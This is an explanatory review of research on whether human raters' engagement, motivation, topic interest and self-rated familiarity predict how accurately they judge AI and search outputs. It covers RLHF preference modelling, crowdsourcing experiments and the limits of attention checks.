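# Annotator engagement and domain interest as predictors of oversight quality

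## What do engagement, interest and oversight quality mean?

AI developers rely on people to judge what their systems produce. These people, called raters or annotators, label, score or compare items, here often the outputs of an AI model. Oversight quality is how well their judgments separate good outputs from bad ones. Raters differ in what they know and in how much they care about the task and about its subject.

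Suppose two raters compare the same pair of chatbot answers to a question about a common cold. One answer recommends rest, fluids, and paracetamol if the fever rises. The other recommends five days of antibiotics. The first rater has done eighty such comparisons since lunch and picks the antibiotic answer after four seconds because it looks more thorough. The second rater, who reads about health most evenings, reads both answers twice and also picks the antibiotic answer, firmly believing that antibiotics stop a cold from getting worse. Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, so both raters are wrong, the first because of inattention and the second because of a false belief.

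The two raters are invented, but the answers are close to a pair used in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026). In that study, 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore read paired transcripts about a cold, a small child's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache, and said which chatbot's advice they would accept. Both chatbots gave the same diagnosis, but one then followed clinical guidelines, while the other followed local habit and recommended antibiotics, an antidiarrhoeal drug or an injection. A small majority of participants (54%) preferred the second chatbot in at least two of the three comparisons, which could be due to chance. One participant called antibiotics "a guarantee", and only two preferred the guideline answer because antibiotics are the wrong treatment for a virus. When the researchers added a sentence of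 explanation to the guideline advice, 85% of a new group of 100 preferred it, so giving a reason seems to have overcome some of the resistance. However, participants were asked which advice they would accept, and nobody had to say which was medically correct.

### How a choice becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs. If several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their rankings, for example by majority. They then fit a reward model, a second model that can score any possible output. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

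For choices between two answers, the reward model usually rests on a short formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score of an answer to the given question, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each vote for the antibiotic answer therefore raises the score of answers like it and lowers the score of the rejected answer.

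The formula has no term for the rater's reasons, so a bored rater's choice counts as much as a convinced rater's. Developers also tend to discard the strength of a preference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work at Anthropic in which raters used an eight-point scale and the developers then reduced each answer to a binary signal. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since it only has to be preferred to the alternative. AI systems now supply some of the preference data too, but the proportion is unknown for the latest models.

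People judge outputs in other settings too. Visitors to Arena, a public website for evaluating models, compare two answers in much the same format. Other raters review a finished draft and approve or correct it. Some doctors, for instance, answer patients' messages by editing AI-written replies, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that this may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 such drafts, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited.

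### Engagement, motivation, interest and knowledge

Engagement is the attention and effort a rater puts into a task, and it can change within an afternoon. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) lists mood, attention, motivation and fatigue as internal factors that affect raters' work, and notes that most methods for matching raters to items leave them out.

Motivation is the reason for doing a task. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, call motivation intrinsic when people do something for its own sake, out of interest and enjoyment, and extrinsic when they do it for any other reason, such as pay or reputation. A rater may find the comparisons tedious but work hard because better chatbots would help patients. Ryan and Deci count this motivation as extrinsic because the value lies in the result,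 but they group it with intrinsic motivation as "autonomous", meaning that the person acts willingly. They also hold that most behaviour has several motives at once, so a rater may both enjoy the work and need the money.

Domain interest is a lasting wish to learn about and deal with a subject. *The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) describes how a situation first triggers a passing interest and then sustains it, after which an individual interest that people carry with them emerges and becomes well developed. Only the later phases are lasting, although a well-designed task might still trigger the earlier ones. In this line of research, interest includes what a person already knows about the subject. That may suit the study of learning, but to ask whether interest helps raters who know little, we have to define it as the wish alone.

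Domain knowledge is what a rater knows about the subject, as shown by a test or a record. Self-reported familiarity is how well the rater says they know it, which is much easier to collect but may be wrong.

An annotator can have some of these qualities without the others. A pharmacist who rates drug answers for extra income while watching television has knowledge without engagement. A student hoping for a bonus may read every word of an answer about crop insurance without being interested in the subject. Someone who likes spotting small differences between texts can enjoy comparing them whatever their topic. An amateur astronomer at the end of a long session may still love astronomy but have stopped reading the answers. A patient who has lived with asthma for thirty years may report great familiarity with it but have no wish to read more about it. The keen amateur in the opening case is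 interested and engaged, and would probably report high familiarity, but lacks the one piece of knowledge that the question required.

The Bangalore study is a rough real-world example. Participants who had recently had the illness in question, or whose close relatives had, did not choose significantly differently from the rest. Education did make a difference, with 64% of those with a degree preferring the guideline chatbot overall, against 28% of those whose schooling had ended by grade 12. Recent experience of an illness is an imperfect measure of familiarity, as education is of knowledge, but familiarity with a cold evidently did not substitute for knowing how to treat it.

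An experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of effort without knowledge. In it, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that could be noticed only by someone who understood the reporting rules. Time spent on the task had almost no raw correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, slower workers were somewhat more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also raised more false alarms. Time on a screen is a crude measure of engagement, since a person can spend it thinking, confused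 or doing something else.

### Measuring oversight quality

The usual yardstick is a gold label, an answer that researchers trust as correct. A rater's accuracy is the share of items on which the rater's answer matches it. For people who review AI output, Beck and colleagues split the mistakes into two kinds:

- Undercorrection is the number of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, divided by the number of wrong outputs.
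- Overcorrection is the number of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong, divided by the number of correct outputs.

Accuracy alone can make a careless reviewer look good when the system under review rarely errs. A doctor who sent all 18 drafts in the simulation without reading them would have handled 14 correctly, for an accuracy of 78% but an undercorrection of 100%. An equally careless reviewer in the emissions experiment, where four of the seven scored items were wrong, would have had an accuracy of only 43% because the system erred more often.

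Undercorrection is also an imperfect measure. It counts a misspelt name and a tenfold overdose as one miss each. It also gives full credit for a lucky rejection. In the emissions experiment, half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong and never had to supply the right one. Omissions may also go uncounted. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that a clinician can find a missing item only by recognising what is absent, and whoever writes the gold labels may overlook it for the same reason. *For the record* nonetheless reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

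Researchers can measure a rater's consistency without a gold label by showing the rater the same item twice and checking whether the answer changes. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) did this two weeks apart with 16 online workers on four language tasks, such as spotting offensive text. The workers agreed with their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time. The sample is small, and the figure probably understates how consistent ordinary ratings are, because the researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Consistency also varies with what the rater is looking for. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), repeated error tags for Italian descriptions of video clips reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing and 0.19 for missing names.

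Consistency cannot reveal a mistake that an annotator makes every time. The keen amateur who wrongly chooses antibiotics will choose them again in two weeks or two years. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its author worked alone to label the grammar of medieval Latin documents and repeated earlier decisions between 99% and 100% of the time, but concluded only that the scheme had been used consistently, not that a second person would have used it in the same way.

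Comparing raters with one another helps a little. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters who judged the same pair twice never changed their score by more than one point on a five-point scale, yet agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Abercrombie and colleagues propose that this pattern, in which raters agree with themselves but not with each other, suggests real differences in perspective, while low agreement of both kinds suggests ambiguous items or poor work. Their own experiment did not support this scheme. Two researchers often disagreed when sorting the items into straightforward, ambiguous and subjective ones, and the final sorting did not explain the agreement figures.

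Interpreting these measures requires distinguishing noise from bias. Noise is scatter that averages out over raters, while bias is a lean in one direction that remains after averaging. If a hundred bored raters click more or less at random, their votes cancel and a faint signal remains from those who were reading. But if a hundred enthusiasts share the belief about antibiotics, a clear majority will choose the wrong answer. Boredom can also produce bias, such as when tired raters all favour the longer text. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected machine-made labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch. They add that agreement between raters can then overstate quality, because the same suggestion has influenced everyone.

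### When a strong opinion is an error

Calling a rating an error assumes that a correct answer exists. Coyne argues that developers use raters in three roles and seldom say which. In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the *evidence* role, they supply information about a fact, either about the world (is this dosage correct?) or about a community (would most people find this offensive?). In the *authority* role, they decide as representatives of the wider population, and their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even where no correct answer exists.

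OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as an example of evidence. The role given to raters determines which measures make sense. Gold labels written by the designers suit extension. Agreement between raters is a suitable measure under extension or when the question has a factual answer, but not when the purpose is to record how views differ within a population or to let that population decide.

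If ratings are treated as evidence, the amateur's rating in favor of antibiotics is an error, because whether they cure a cold is a question of fact. If ratings are treated as an extension of the designers' judgment, it is also an error when the designers want advice that follows guidelines. The same person might also complain that the chatbot offers too many options and should just say what to do. If the designers have fixed a house style, raters who mark it down are making a mistake. If the designers want to learn what the public likes, the complaint is a useful observation. If they have handed the decision to a representative panel, the complaint is a vote.

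A single choice between two answers combines judgments of different qualities. Several participants in Bangalore described the chatbot that gave familiar advice as smarter, more human or more empathetic, though the two chatbots differed only in the treatment they recommended. Their beliefs about medicine had affected how they judged the chatbot's manner. Judgments of content and manner may also diverge with the rater's expertise. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same medical answers, and the ChatGPT answers that physicians scored as more accurate and complete were the ones that laypeople found harder to understand. Fifteen raters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits Coyne's recommendation that developers collect separate ratings for separate qualities. Coyne also warns that an instruction to check whether outputs are "helpful,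 truthful, and harmless" leaves raters unsure whose standard to apply. Raters with strong views have more opinions of their own to apply when the standard is unclear.

Whether to select raters for their interest therefore depends on their role. It may make sense when the task is to find a fact. But when the panel's judgments are supposed to carry authority, it undermines that authority, because enthusiasts are not a representative sample, however carefully they read.

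When a rating depends on facts, there are two competing predictions about the effect of interest. The first is that interest improves accuracy by increasing effort. On this view, people who like a subject read both answers to the end and are less tempted to satisfice, that is, to give an acceptable answer with little effort. Ryan and Deci report a similar link among students, who work harder and get better marks when their motivation is autonomous, though a school course rewards months of learning and a rating may take a minute. If effort is what matters, interested raters should miss fewer errors on every topic where they know enough to recognise one.

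The other prediction is that interest makes raters biased. People who have followed a subject for years have usually taken sides in it, and close reading gives them more material to defend their side. Interested raters would then be highly consistent and do well on neutral items, but make the same mistakes wherever they share a view. For example, a keen amateur could catch a misprinted dosage that a bored rater would miss, and still vote for the answer recommending antibiotics.

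## Do raters who report interest or familiarity judge more accurately?

### Satisficing

The prediction that interested raters judge better because they try harder comes from survey research. To answer a question well, a respondent has to understand it, search memory for relevant information, weigh it, and translate the result into one of the available answers. Jon Krosnick argued in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) that when this takes a lot of effort, some people satisfice. They may search memory and weigh the results in a partial or biased way, or skip both steps and pick whatever looks reasonable. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, had already examined the idea using answers to a 1980 American survey.

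According to the theory, people satisfice more as a task gets harder, and less as their ability and motivation rise. A rough formula, in arbitrary units, is:

tendency to satisfice = difficulty / (ability × motivation)

Suppose a rater has an ability of 1, and an interesting subject raises the rater's motivation from 1 to 2. On a hard item with a difficulty of 4, the tendency to satisfice falls from 4 to 2. On an easy item with a difficulty of 1, it falls only from 1 to 0.5. Interest should therefore matter most on hard items. By the same arithmetic, it should matter more for less able raters, as long as they know enough to recognise the right answer.

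Interest is only one source of motivation, however. Raters may also want the money, worry about their reputation on a platform, or know that a researcher is watching. If these pressures already make people read carefully, interest adds little. We should therefore expect the accuracy gap between bored and interested raters to be large in an anonymous crowd that nobody checks and small among supervised or screened raters.

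Political surveys fit the theory fairly well. Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026), in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics*, cite earlier findings that people interested in politics were less likely to give the same answer to every item in a list and spent longer on demanding questions. Holland and Christian's *The Influence of Topic Interest and Interactive Probing on Responses* (2009) reports that interest in the topic also affected whether people answered open-ended questions and how good their answers were. When asked for more detail, very interested people improved their answers the most, while many of the less interested ignored the request.

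These results concern effort more than accuracy, because an opinion about a government has no gold label. The surveys probably understate how much effort depends on interest, since the least interested people never start them. *The role of topic interest and topic salience* (Keusch, 2013) cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents said an interesting topic was an important reason for taking part.

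### An experiment with book pages

Search engine evaluation provides a better test. Developers need people to judge whether each document an engine finds is relevant to the query, and researchers can compare these judgments with gold labels. For *An Analysis of Human Factors and Label Accuracy in Crowdsourcing Relevance Judgments*, Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling (2013) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to judge 800 scanned pages from old books across eight search topics. For one topic, the sinking of the Titanic, an eyewitness account or a poem counted as relevant but a critique of the poem did not. The gold labels came from volunteer researchers who had already judged the pages. By design, 40% of the pages were relevant.

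The researchers varied three conditions. They paid either 10 or 25 cents per task, put either five or ten pages in a task, and either let anyone take part or admitted only workers with more than 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Three workers judged each of the 800 pages under each of the eight combinations, which gave 19,200 accepted labels. The researchers rejected about a quarter of the submitted tasks and offered them again, because the workers had spent under 20 seconds a page and had also skipped most of a simple check, which was to type the last word of each page. Including the rejected work, 348 people produced 26,220 labels.

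In each task, workers also gave their main reason for accepting it, rated their familiarity with the topic on a four-point scale, and said whether they found the task boring, OK or interesting. The table shows how accuracy varied with their answers. Every label has equal weight in the first two columns, while every worker has equal weight in the last, however many tasks they did.

| Worker's answer | All labels | Accepted labels only | Average worker, all work |
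|---|---|---|---|
| Came for fun | 44% | 60% | 55% |
| Came to build a reputation | 43% | 60% | 56% |
| Came for money | 59% | 64% | 58% |
| Came to help out | 58% | 62% | 57% |
| Found the task boring | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Found the task OK | 57% | 65% | 59% |
| Found the task interesting | 56% | 61% | 58% |
| Familiarity 0 (minimal) | 61% | 67% | 55% |
| Familiarity 1 | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| Familiarity 2 | 52% | 63% | 57% |
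| Familiarity 3 (extensive) | 45% | 58% | 45% |

All of these figures are low. The accepted labels averaged 63%, while marking every page as irrelevant would have scored 60% and tossing a coin about 50%. One reason is that relevance is partly a matter of opinion. Kazai and colleagues note that even trained assessors agree with each other on only 70% to 80% of documents.

### Why people there for fun did so badly

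In the first column, labels from people who came for fun were 15 percentage points less accurate than labels from people who came for money, which seems to contradict the idea that enjoyment improves work. Kazai and colleagues suggest that people looking for entertainment skip the pages that don't entertain them. Because the researchers counted missing labels as errors, this could explain how a group did worse than chance.

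People who came for fun were probably not careless in general. The last column shows that the average worker in that group scored 55%, only three points below the average worker who came for money. Accuracy per worker can differ this much from accuracy per label because most workers on such platforms do one or two tasks, while a few do dozens. An invented group of ten people who came for fun gives almost exactly the experiment's figures. Nine of them do two tasks each and get 60% of the labels right. The tenth does ten tasks, leaves most of the pages blank and gets 15% right. The average worker scores (9 × 60 + 15) / 10 = 55.5%, but only (18 × 60 + 10 × 15) / 28 = 44% of all labels are right, because the tenth person did more than a third of the work.

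The rejected tasks support this explanation. The researchers rejected about 27% of the tasks from both the people who came for fun and those who came for money. But we can infer from the averages before and after filtering that the rejected "fun" tasks were only about 14% accurate, against 49% for the rejected "money" tasks. Careless workers who gave fun as their reason had probably left most pages blank, while those who gave money had at least clicked on something. After filtering, the gap shrank to four points (60% against 64%), and motive was no longer significantly related to accuracy in the statistical tests.

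The stated motives may also be unreliable. Somewhat more workers said they were there for fun when tasks paid less. Kazai and colleagues suggest that some workers who were unhappy with the pay may have persuaded themselves that they were working for another reason, such as fun.

The results for boredom seem closer to what the theory predicts. Across all the work, labels from bored workers were 47% accurate, against 56% to 57% for the rest, though moderately interested workers were as accurate as highly interested ones. In the accepted work, bored and interested workers both scored 61%, and those who found the task OK did best. When each worker was counted equally, bored workers still trailed by five to seven points after filtering (55%, against 60% to 62%), but that figure comes from only 56 people and 93 tasks.

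Kazai and colleagues also looked at how the rejected workers had failed. Those who were bored handed in incomplete tasks. Those who found the task OK were the fastest and mostly labelled at random. Those who called it interesting labelled more pages and spent longer on each, but their labels were still poor. Interest seems to have made them try harder without making them accurate. The bored workers who passed the filter still took time and care over their pages.

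This matches the expectation that interest matters most when nothing else motivates people. Much of the harm from boredom came from people who barely did the job, and a simple filter removed many of them. Among those who did the job properly, interest made little difference.

### What higher pay changed

Pay had a similar effect. Raising it from 10 to 25 cents per task increased the accuracy of all labels from 52% to 60%, and the accuracy of accepted labels from 61% to 65%. Workers' average accuracy rose only from 55% to 58%, which could be due to chance. Workers of similar quality took part at both levels of pay, but the labels improved largely because the accurate workers did more of the tasks when pay was higher.

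Higher pay did not always improve accuracy. In the five-page tasks that anyone could take, accepted labels were 62% accurate at the lower pay and 55% at the higher. Among all tasks open to everyone, 115 of the better-paid ones came from workers who had typed enough words to pass the filter but called more than 80% of the pages relevant, compared with only five at the lower pay. Higher pay had evidently attracted people who knew how to appear to be doing the work. When pay is calculated per page, accuracy in the accepted work rose from 60% at 1 cent to 67% at 2.5 cents, then fell to 63% at 5 cents.

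Selecting workers by their record made a bigger difference than pay. Across all the work, labels from screened workers were 64% accurate, against 48% for the rest. After the researchers applied their filter, the difference fell to six points (66% against 60%), so screening by the platform's records and filtering had excluded some of the same people.

### Why claims of familiarity mislead

Workers who claimed to know the most about a topic judged it least accurately. Accuracy across all labels fell from 61% at the lowest level of claimed familiarity to 45% at the highest. Nearly all of the decline came from unscreened workers, whose accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. Screened workers' accuracy stayed between about 60% and 67%, whatever familiarity they claimed.

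Careless clicking explains part of this. Workers claimed extensive familiarity in about 8% of accepted tasks, but someone who clicks at random on a four-point scale will choose that rating 25% of the time. Suppose honest workers complete 1,000 tasks and claim extensive familiarity in 80, while random clickers complete 200 and claim it in 50. Random clickers then account for a sixth of all tasks but 38% of those where the worker claimed extensive familiarity. In the experiment, workers claimed extensive familiarity in about 18% of the rejected tasks, and the share of tasks that the researchers rejected rose steadily with claimed familiarity, from 12% at the lowest level to 43% at the highest.

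Other workers may have exaggerated on purpose. Workers were told that the familiarity rating would not affect their pay, but those with no reputation on the platform may not have believed this, or may have wanted to look competent. Unscreened workers also reported slightly more interest than screened ones and called the task difficult less often. Kazai and colleagues observe that the unscreened workers' answers would look more attractive to an employer, although their work was worse.

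People can also sincerely overestimate their knowledge. In *Are Self-Assessments Reliable Indicators of Topic Knowledge?*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2010) review education research in which strong students tended to underrate themselves and weak students tended to overrate themselves. If raters do the same, their self-ratings will differ less than their actual knowledge does.

The filter removed only some of the decline in Kazai's experiment, and the accuracy of accepted labels still fell from 67% to 58% as claimed familiarity rose. *Effects of objective and subjective competence* (Samimi, Ravana and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which 154 crowd workers judged whether web documents were relevant to a search and took a ten-question vocabulary test. The researchers dropped any task in which the worker scored three or less on the test, about the score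 expected from guessing. Accuracy in the remaining work was about 67%, 75%, 71% and 60% from the lowest to the highest level of claimed knowledge, so the workers who claimed to know the most were the least accurate.

Samimi and colleagues offer two explanations. Incompetent workers may overestimate what they know, or the claims may be true, and knowledgeable workers may hold firmer opinions and disagree more often with the assessor who wrote the gold labels. The second explanation is plausible for relevance judgments, since someone who has read ten books on the Titanic could have good reasons to reject a page that a volunteer accepted. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the researchers never tested what workers knew about the topics. It does show that a short vocabulary test can be more useful than a self-rating. Workers with high vocabulary scores judged 76% of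 documents correctly, against 62% for those with lower scores, and the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.32.

Other self-reports in the same experiment did predict accuracy. Accuracy rose from 47% when workers had no confidence in the judgment they had just made to 73% when they were very confident. It fell from 80% on judgments they found easy to 57% on those they found difficult. Workers evidently had some sense of how well they had judged a particular document, even though their general claims about the topic were misleading. These reports can still miss errors, since a rater who firmly believes that antibiotics cure colds will also feel confident and find the choice easy.

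Some evidence supports self-rated familiarity. Cole and colleagues asked 40 students in biology, pharmacy and related subjects how familiar they were with several topics in genomics. The students also rated their knowledge of 409 medical subject headings, from which the researchers calculated a knowledge score for each topic. Familiarity rose with this score, though with a lot of variation between students. But the score was also based on self-ratings, so a student who exaggerated throughout would have looked consistent. The study therefore shows that people's general and detailed claims about their knowledge agree, but not that either is true.

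### Interest in the task and interest in its subject

Kazai and colleagues asked workers whether the task was interesting, not whether its topic was. Someone interested in the history of the Titanic might well find it dull to sort badly scanned pages and type the last word of each. Workers who said they were more familiar with a topic generally found the task less interesting.

Ruthven, Baillie and Elsweiler (2007), in *The relative effects of knowledge, interest and confidence in assessing relevance*, studied interest in the subject itself. Assessors at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems, filled in a questionnaire about each search topic they would judge. Interest, knowledge and confidence each affected how many documents the assessors marked as relevant, how they divided these between marginally and highly relevant, and how well they could predict which documents they would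 accept.

*Examining Assessor Attributes at HARD 2005*, a related paper by Baillie and Ruthven (2006), describes six assessors who covered 50 topics. They reported high interest in 30 of the topics but high familiarity with only four, so people can easily be interested in subjects they know little about. The assessor who filled in the questionnaire for a topic also made the official judgments on it. There was no outside standard to compare these judgments with, so the study could detect a change in them but could not show whether it was an improvement.

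Suppose 40 of 100 documents are relevant. A strict assessor accepts 32 of them and eight irrelevant ones, and is 84% accurate. A more generous assessor accepts 38 relevant documents and 22 irrelevant ones, and is 76% accurate. The generous assessor misses fewer relevant documents but raises more false alarms. If interest makes people more generous, it could help when missing a relevant document is the more serious error and do harm when a false alarm is. Without gold labels, we would see only that one assessor accepted 40 documents and the other 60.

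Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, came closer to testing whether interest in a subject improves accuracy. They asked 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, to each name two things they really wanted to look up, such as what caused the 2008 recession. Each participant then judged 90 web pages, a third of them for their own searches and the rest for other people's. For 16 of the searches, they compared the judgments of five other people with those of the person whose search it was.

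The outsiders agreed with that person 79% of the time. Neither interest in the topic nor self-rated knowledge of it made a significant difference to agreement. The study is a weak test of knowledge, because most outsiders reported having almost none. It is a better test of interest, since their interest ratings were spread quite evenly over the first six points of a seven-point scale. With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

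We would also expect interest to matter little under this study's conditions. Participants came to a laboratory, received £24 for the whole study, and knew that they would have to explain their judgments afterwards. One said that "it was hard to care whether a document was relevant or not", but participants generally worked harder on the searches that interested them less. They spent more time per word on other people's searches than on their own, and went back to the search description about three times as often. They seem to have made up for their unfamiliarity by working harder, which bored workers in an anonymous crowd have less reason to do.

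The interviews suggest one way interest can make a rater less accurate. One participant accepted a page for someone who wanted the release dates of two films, although the page did not give the dates. The participant found the page interesting and thought the other person would find it useful. Such a rater is engaged and means well, but has stopped applying the criterion in the instructions. This could produce the effect Ruthven and colleagues found, though they had no opportunity to interview their assessors.

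Gummer and colleagues measured interest in a survey and interest in its topics in the same people. They asked 1,101 members of a German online panel how interesting they found survey questions on nine topics, from well-being to migration. Each person then matched three survey questions to their topics, a task with right answers. Of the participants, 56% got all three right and 7% got none. People who found the survey as a whole very interesting were 11 percentage points more likely to place a question correctly than those who found it uninteresting. Interest in the question's topic made no difference. Education made the largest difference, with a gap of 16 points between the highest and lowest levels.

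The task probably favoured people who were interested in the survey, because placing a question about migration under "Flight and Migration" requires careful reading but no knowledge of migration. When a question requires facts, interest in the subject may help because interested people have already learned them. Gummer and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people interested in a topic were more likely to answer knowledge questions about it correctly. Interest would then improve accuracy through knowledge, which a test can measure directly.

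The timing of the questions also makes the results for interest in the task hard to interpret. Gummer and colleagues asked about the survey at its end, and Kazai and colleagues asked about boredom at the bottom of each task. People may have enjoyed the work more because they understood what to do, in which case accuracy would be producing interest. Neither study randomly assigned people to a dull or an interesting version of the same work, which would have shown the direction of the effect.

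### From search results to chatbot answers

None of these experiments involved rating chatbot answers, but judging relevance is similar work. In both tasks, people read short texts one after another and make quick choices, often for a small fixed payment. The results suggest that developers can predict raters' accuracy better from a short test or a record of past work than by asking raters how interested they are or how well they know a subject.

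Workers who skipped pages in Kazai's experiment were easy to spot, but raters comparing two chatbot answers may not be able to leave anything blank. A rater who has to choose can click at random and still agree with the gold label half the time, which looks much more like honest work on difficult items.

Random clicks also weaken the training signal. If a share c of all choices is random, the probability that a reward model learns from is:

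observed P = (1 − c) × true P + c/2

If the better answer in a pair should score two points higher than the other, attentive raters will prefer it 88% of the time. If a quarter of the choices are random, which is about the share of tasks that Kazai and colleagues rejected, the observed preference falls to 79%. The reward model would then still score the better answer higher, but by about 1.3 points instead of two.

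## Can attention checks tell engaged raters from careless ones?

Random clicks can pass for honest work, so researchers need ways to detect careless raters. Most available methods come from online surveys. *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys* (Shamon and Berning, 2020) divides them into checks that researchers put in the questionnaire and signs of carelessness that they look for in the answers.

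### What each check detects

| Method | How it works | Who can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed item | The wording of an item names the answer to choose, such as "applies completely" | Someone who reads each line but gives the real questions no thought |
| Bogus item | Only one answer is possible, as with "I was born on February 30th" | Someone whose careless clicks fall at the right end of the scale |
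| Instructional manipulation check | The instructions above an ordinary-looking question ask people to ignore it and do something else | Someone who reads instructions but hurries through the questions |
| Response time | Researchers flag anyone who answers faster than a person can read | Someone who leaves the page open while doing something else |
| Identical answers | Researchers flag people who give the same answer all the way down a list, or always pick the left-hand text | Someone who varies their clicks |
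| Repeated items | People judge the same item twice, sometimes in different words | Someone who makes the same mistake both times |
| Hidden gold items | Researchers mix in ordinary items whose right answer they know | Someone who guesses well, or who works only on the easy items |

Shamon and Berning point out that an instructed item requires only reading and clicking, with no memory or judgment, while a bogus item requires every step of answering a question. But even a bogus item is easy. A rater can know that nobody is born on 30 February and still choose between two long medical answers after reading only the first line of each.

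Hidden gold items are closest to the rating work itself, but people can fail them through ignorance as well as carelessness. If the two answers about a cold were a gold item, both the bored rater and the keen amateur would fail it, and the developers could not tell which of them had stopped reading. To test attention alone, the item has to be so easy that anyone who reads it will get it right. One example is a chatbot answer that simply repeats the user's question. (Developers can also use gold items to give accurate raters more weight, which is a separate matter from catching careless ones.)

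### Two kinds of mistake

A check can miss careless raters and can also catch attentive ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 raters are careless, and that 60% of the careless raters and 5% of the attentive ones fail a check. The developers then remove 60 careless people and 45 attentive ones, so 43% of the people they remove were doing their job. Of the 895 who remain, 40 are still careless. In general:

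careless share after the check = c(1 − s) / [c(1 − s) + (1 − c)(1 − f)]

Here c is the careless share at the start, s is the share of careless raters who fail, and f is the share of attentive raters who fail. In the example, the check lowers the careless share from 10% to 4.5%. If 600 of the 1,000 raters had been careless, 240 of the 620 who passed the same check would have been careless, or 39%.

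The benefit to a reward model may be small. If careless raters choose at random and the better answer should score two points higher, the model would learn a lead of about 1.7 points without the check and 1.85 with it. People who got past one easy check are likely to get past another, so a second check of the same kind would probably leave more than the 16 careless raters expected if the two checks' errors were independent.

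### Testing the checks on Mechanical Turk

Researchers usually don't know these error rates, because they have no separate record of who was paying attention. For *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) created one. In 2024 they gave 1,331 American workers a questionnaire about either mobile phone use or boredom, with every item repeated in different words. Attentive people should answer both versions similarly, so they used the correlation between each person's two sets of answers to measure reliability.

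The researchers compared workers recruited without any requirements, workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, and "Master workers", whom Amazon selects for their past performance. Each worker saw five checks. Two were arithmetic problems, such as 17 − 12, and two were obvious statements, such as that someone who has run a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired. The last was an absurd statement, that a person diagnosed with cancer "is likely to feel glad".

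Nearly everyone got the sums right. But in the main experiment, only about 40% of the workers in the first two groups also responded correctly to both obvious statements, and fewer than 20% passed all five checks. At least 90% of the Master workers passed all five.

Excluding workers who failed the checks improved reliability surprisingly little. Among workers recruited without requirements, the average correlation was 0.11. It was almost unchanged after excluding those who failed the sums, and rose only to 0.16 after also excluding those who failed the obvious statements. Even among the few who passed everything, it stayed below 0.5. Master workers averaged about 0.7 before any exclusions.

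Shimoni and Axelrod suspect that the sums failed as a filter because numbers stand out in a page of text, so even people who were skimming noticed them. The obvious statements were a weak filter because their correct answers were at the "agree" end of the scale, and the ordinary workers tended to give higher scores than the Master workers throughout. Someone who agreed with everything would have passed both and failed only the statement about cancer.

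Strict scoring probably made the ordinary workers look somewhat worse than they were. Workers failed if they only mildly agreed that the runner would be tired (5 out of 7) or chose 2 instead of 1 for the cancer statement. People who honestly feel much the same about every item also score low on the reliability measure, because their answers vary too little to correlate. There were also few Master workers (59 in the main experiment), and they were about 12 years older on average. In the repeat experiment, which used the boredom questionnaire, people in the other groups who passed all five checks came closer to the Master workers' reliability. Still, a gap between 0.11 and 0.7 is hard to explain by scoring alone.

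Requiring a 95% approval rate made no significant difference. Screening by record had worked much better in Kazai's experiment more than a decade earlier. Shimoni and Axelrod cite a later finding that almost all workers on the platform have approval rates above 95%, possibly because employers rarely reject work. A record is informative only if poor work damages it. Amazon's monitoring of Master workers seems to meet this condition, although the company doesn't publish its criteria.

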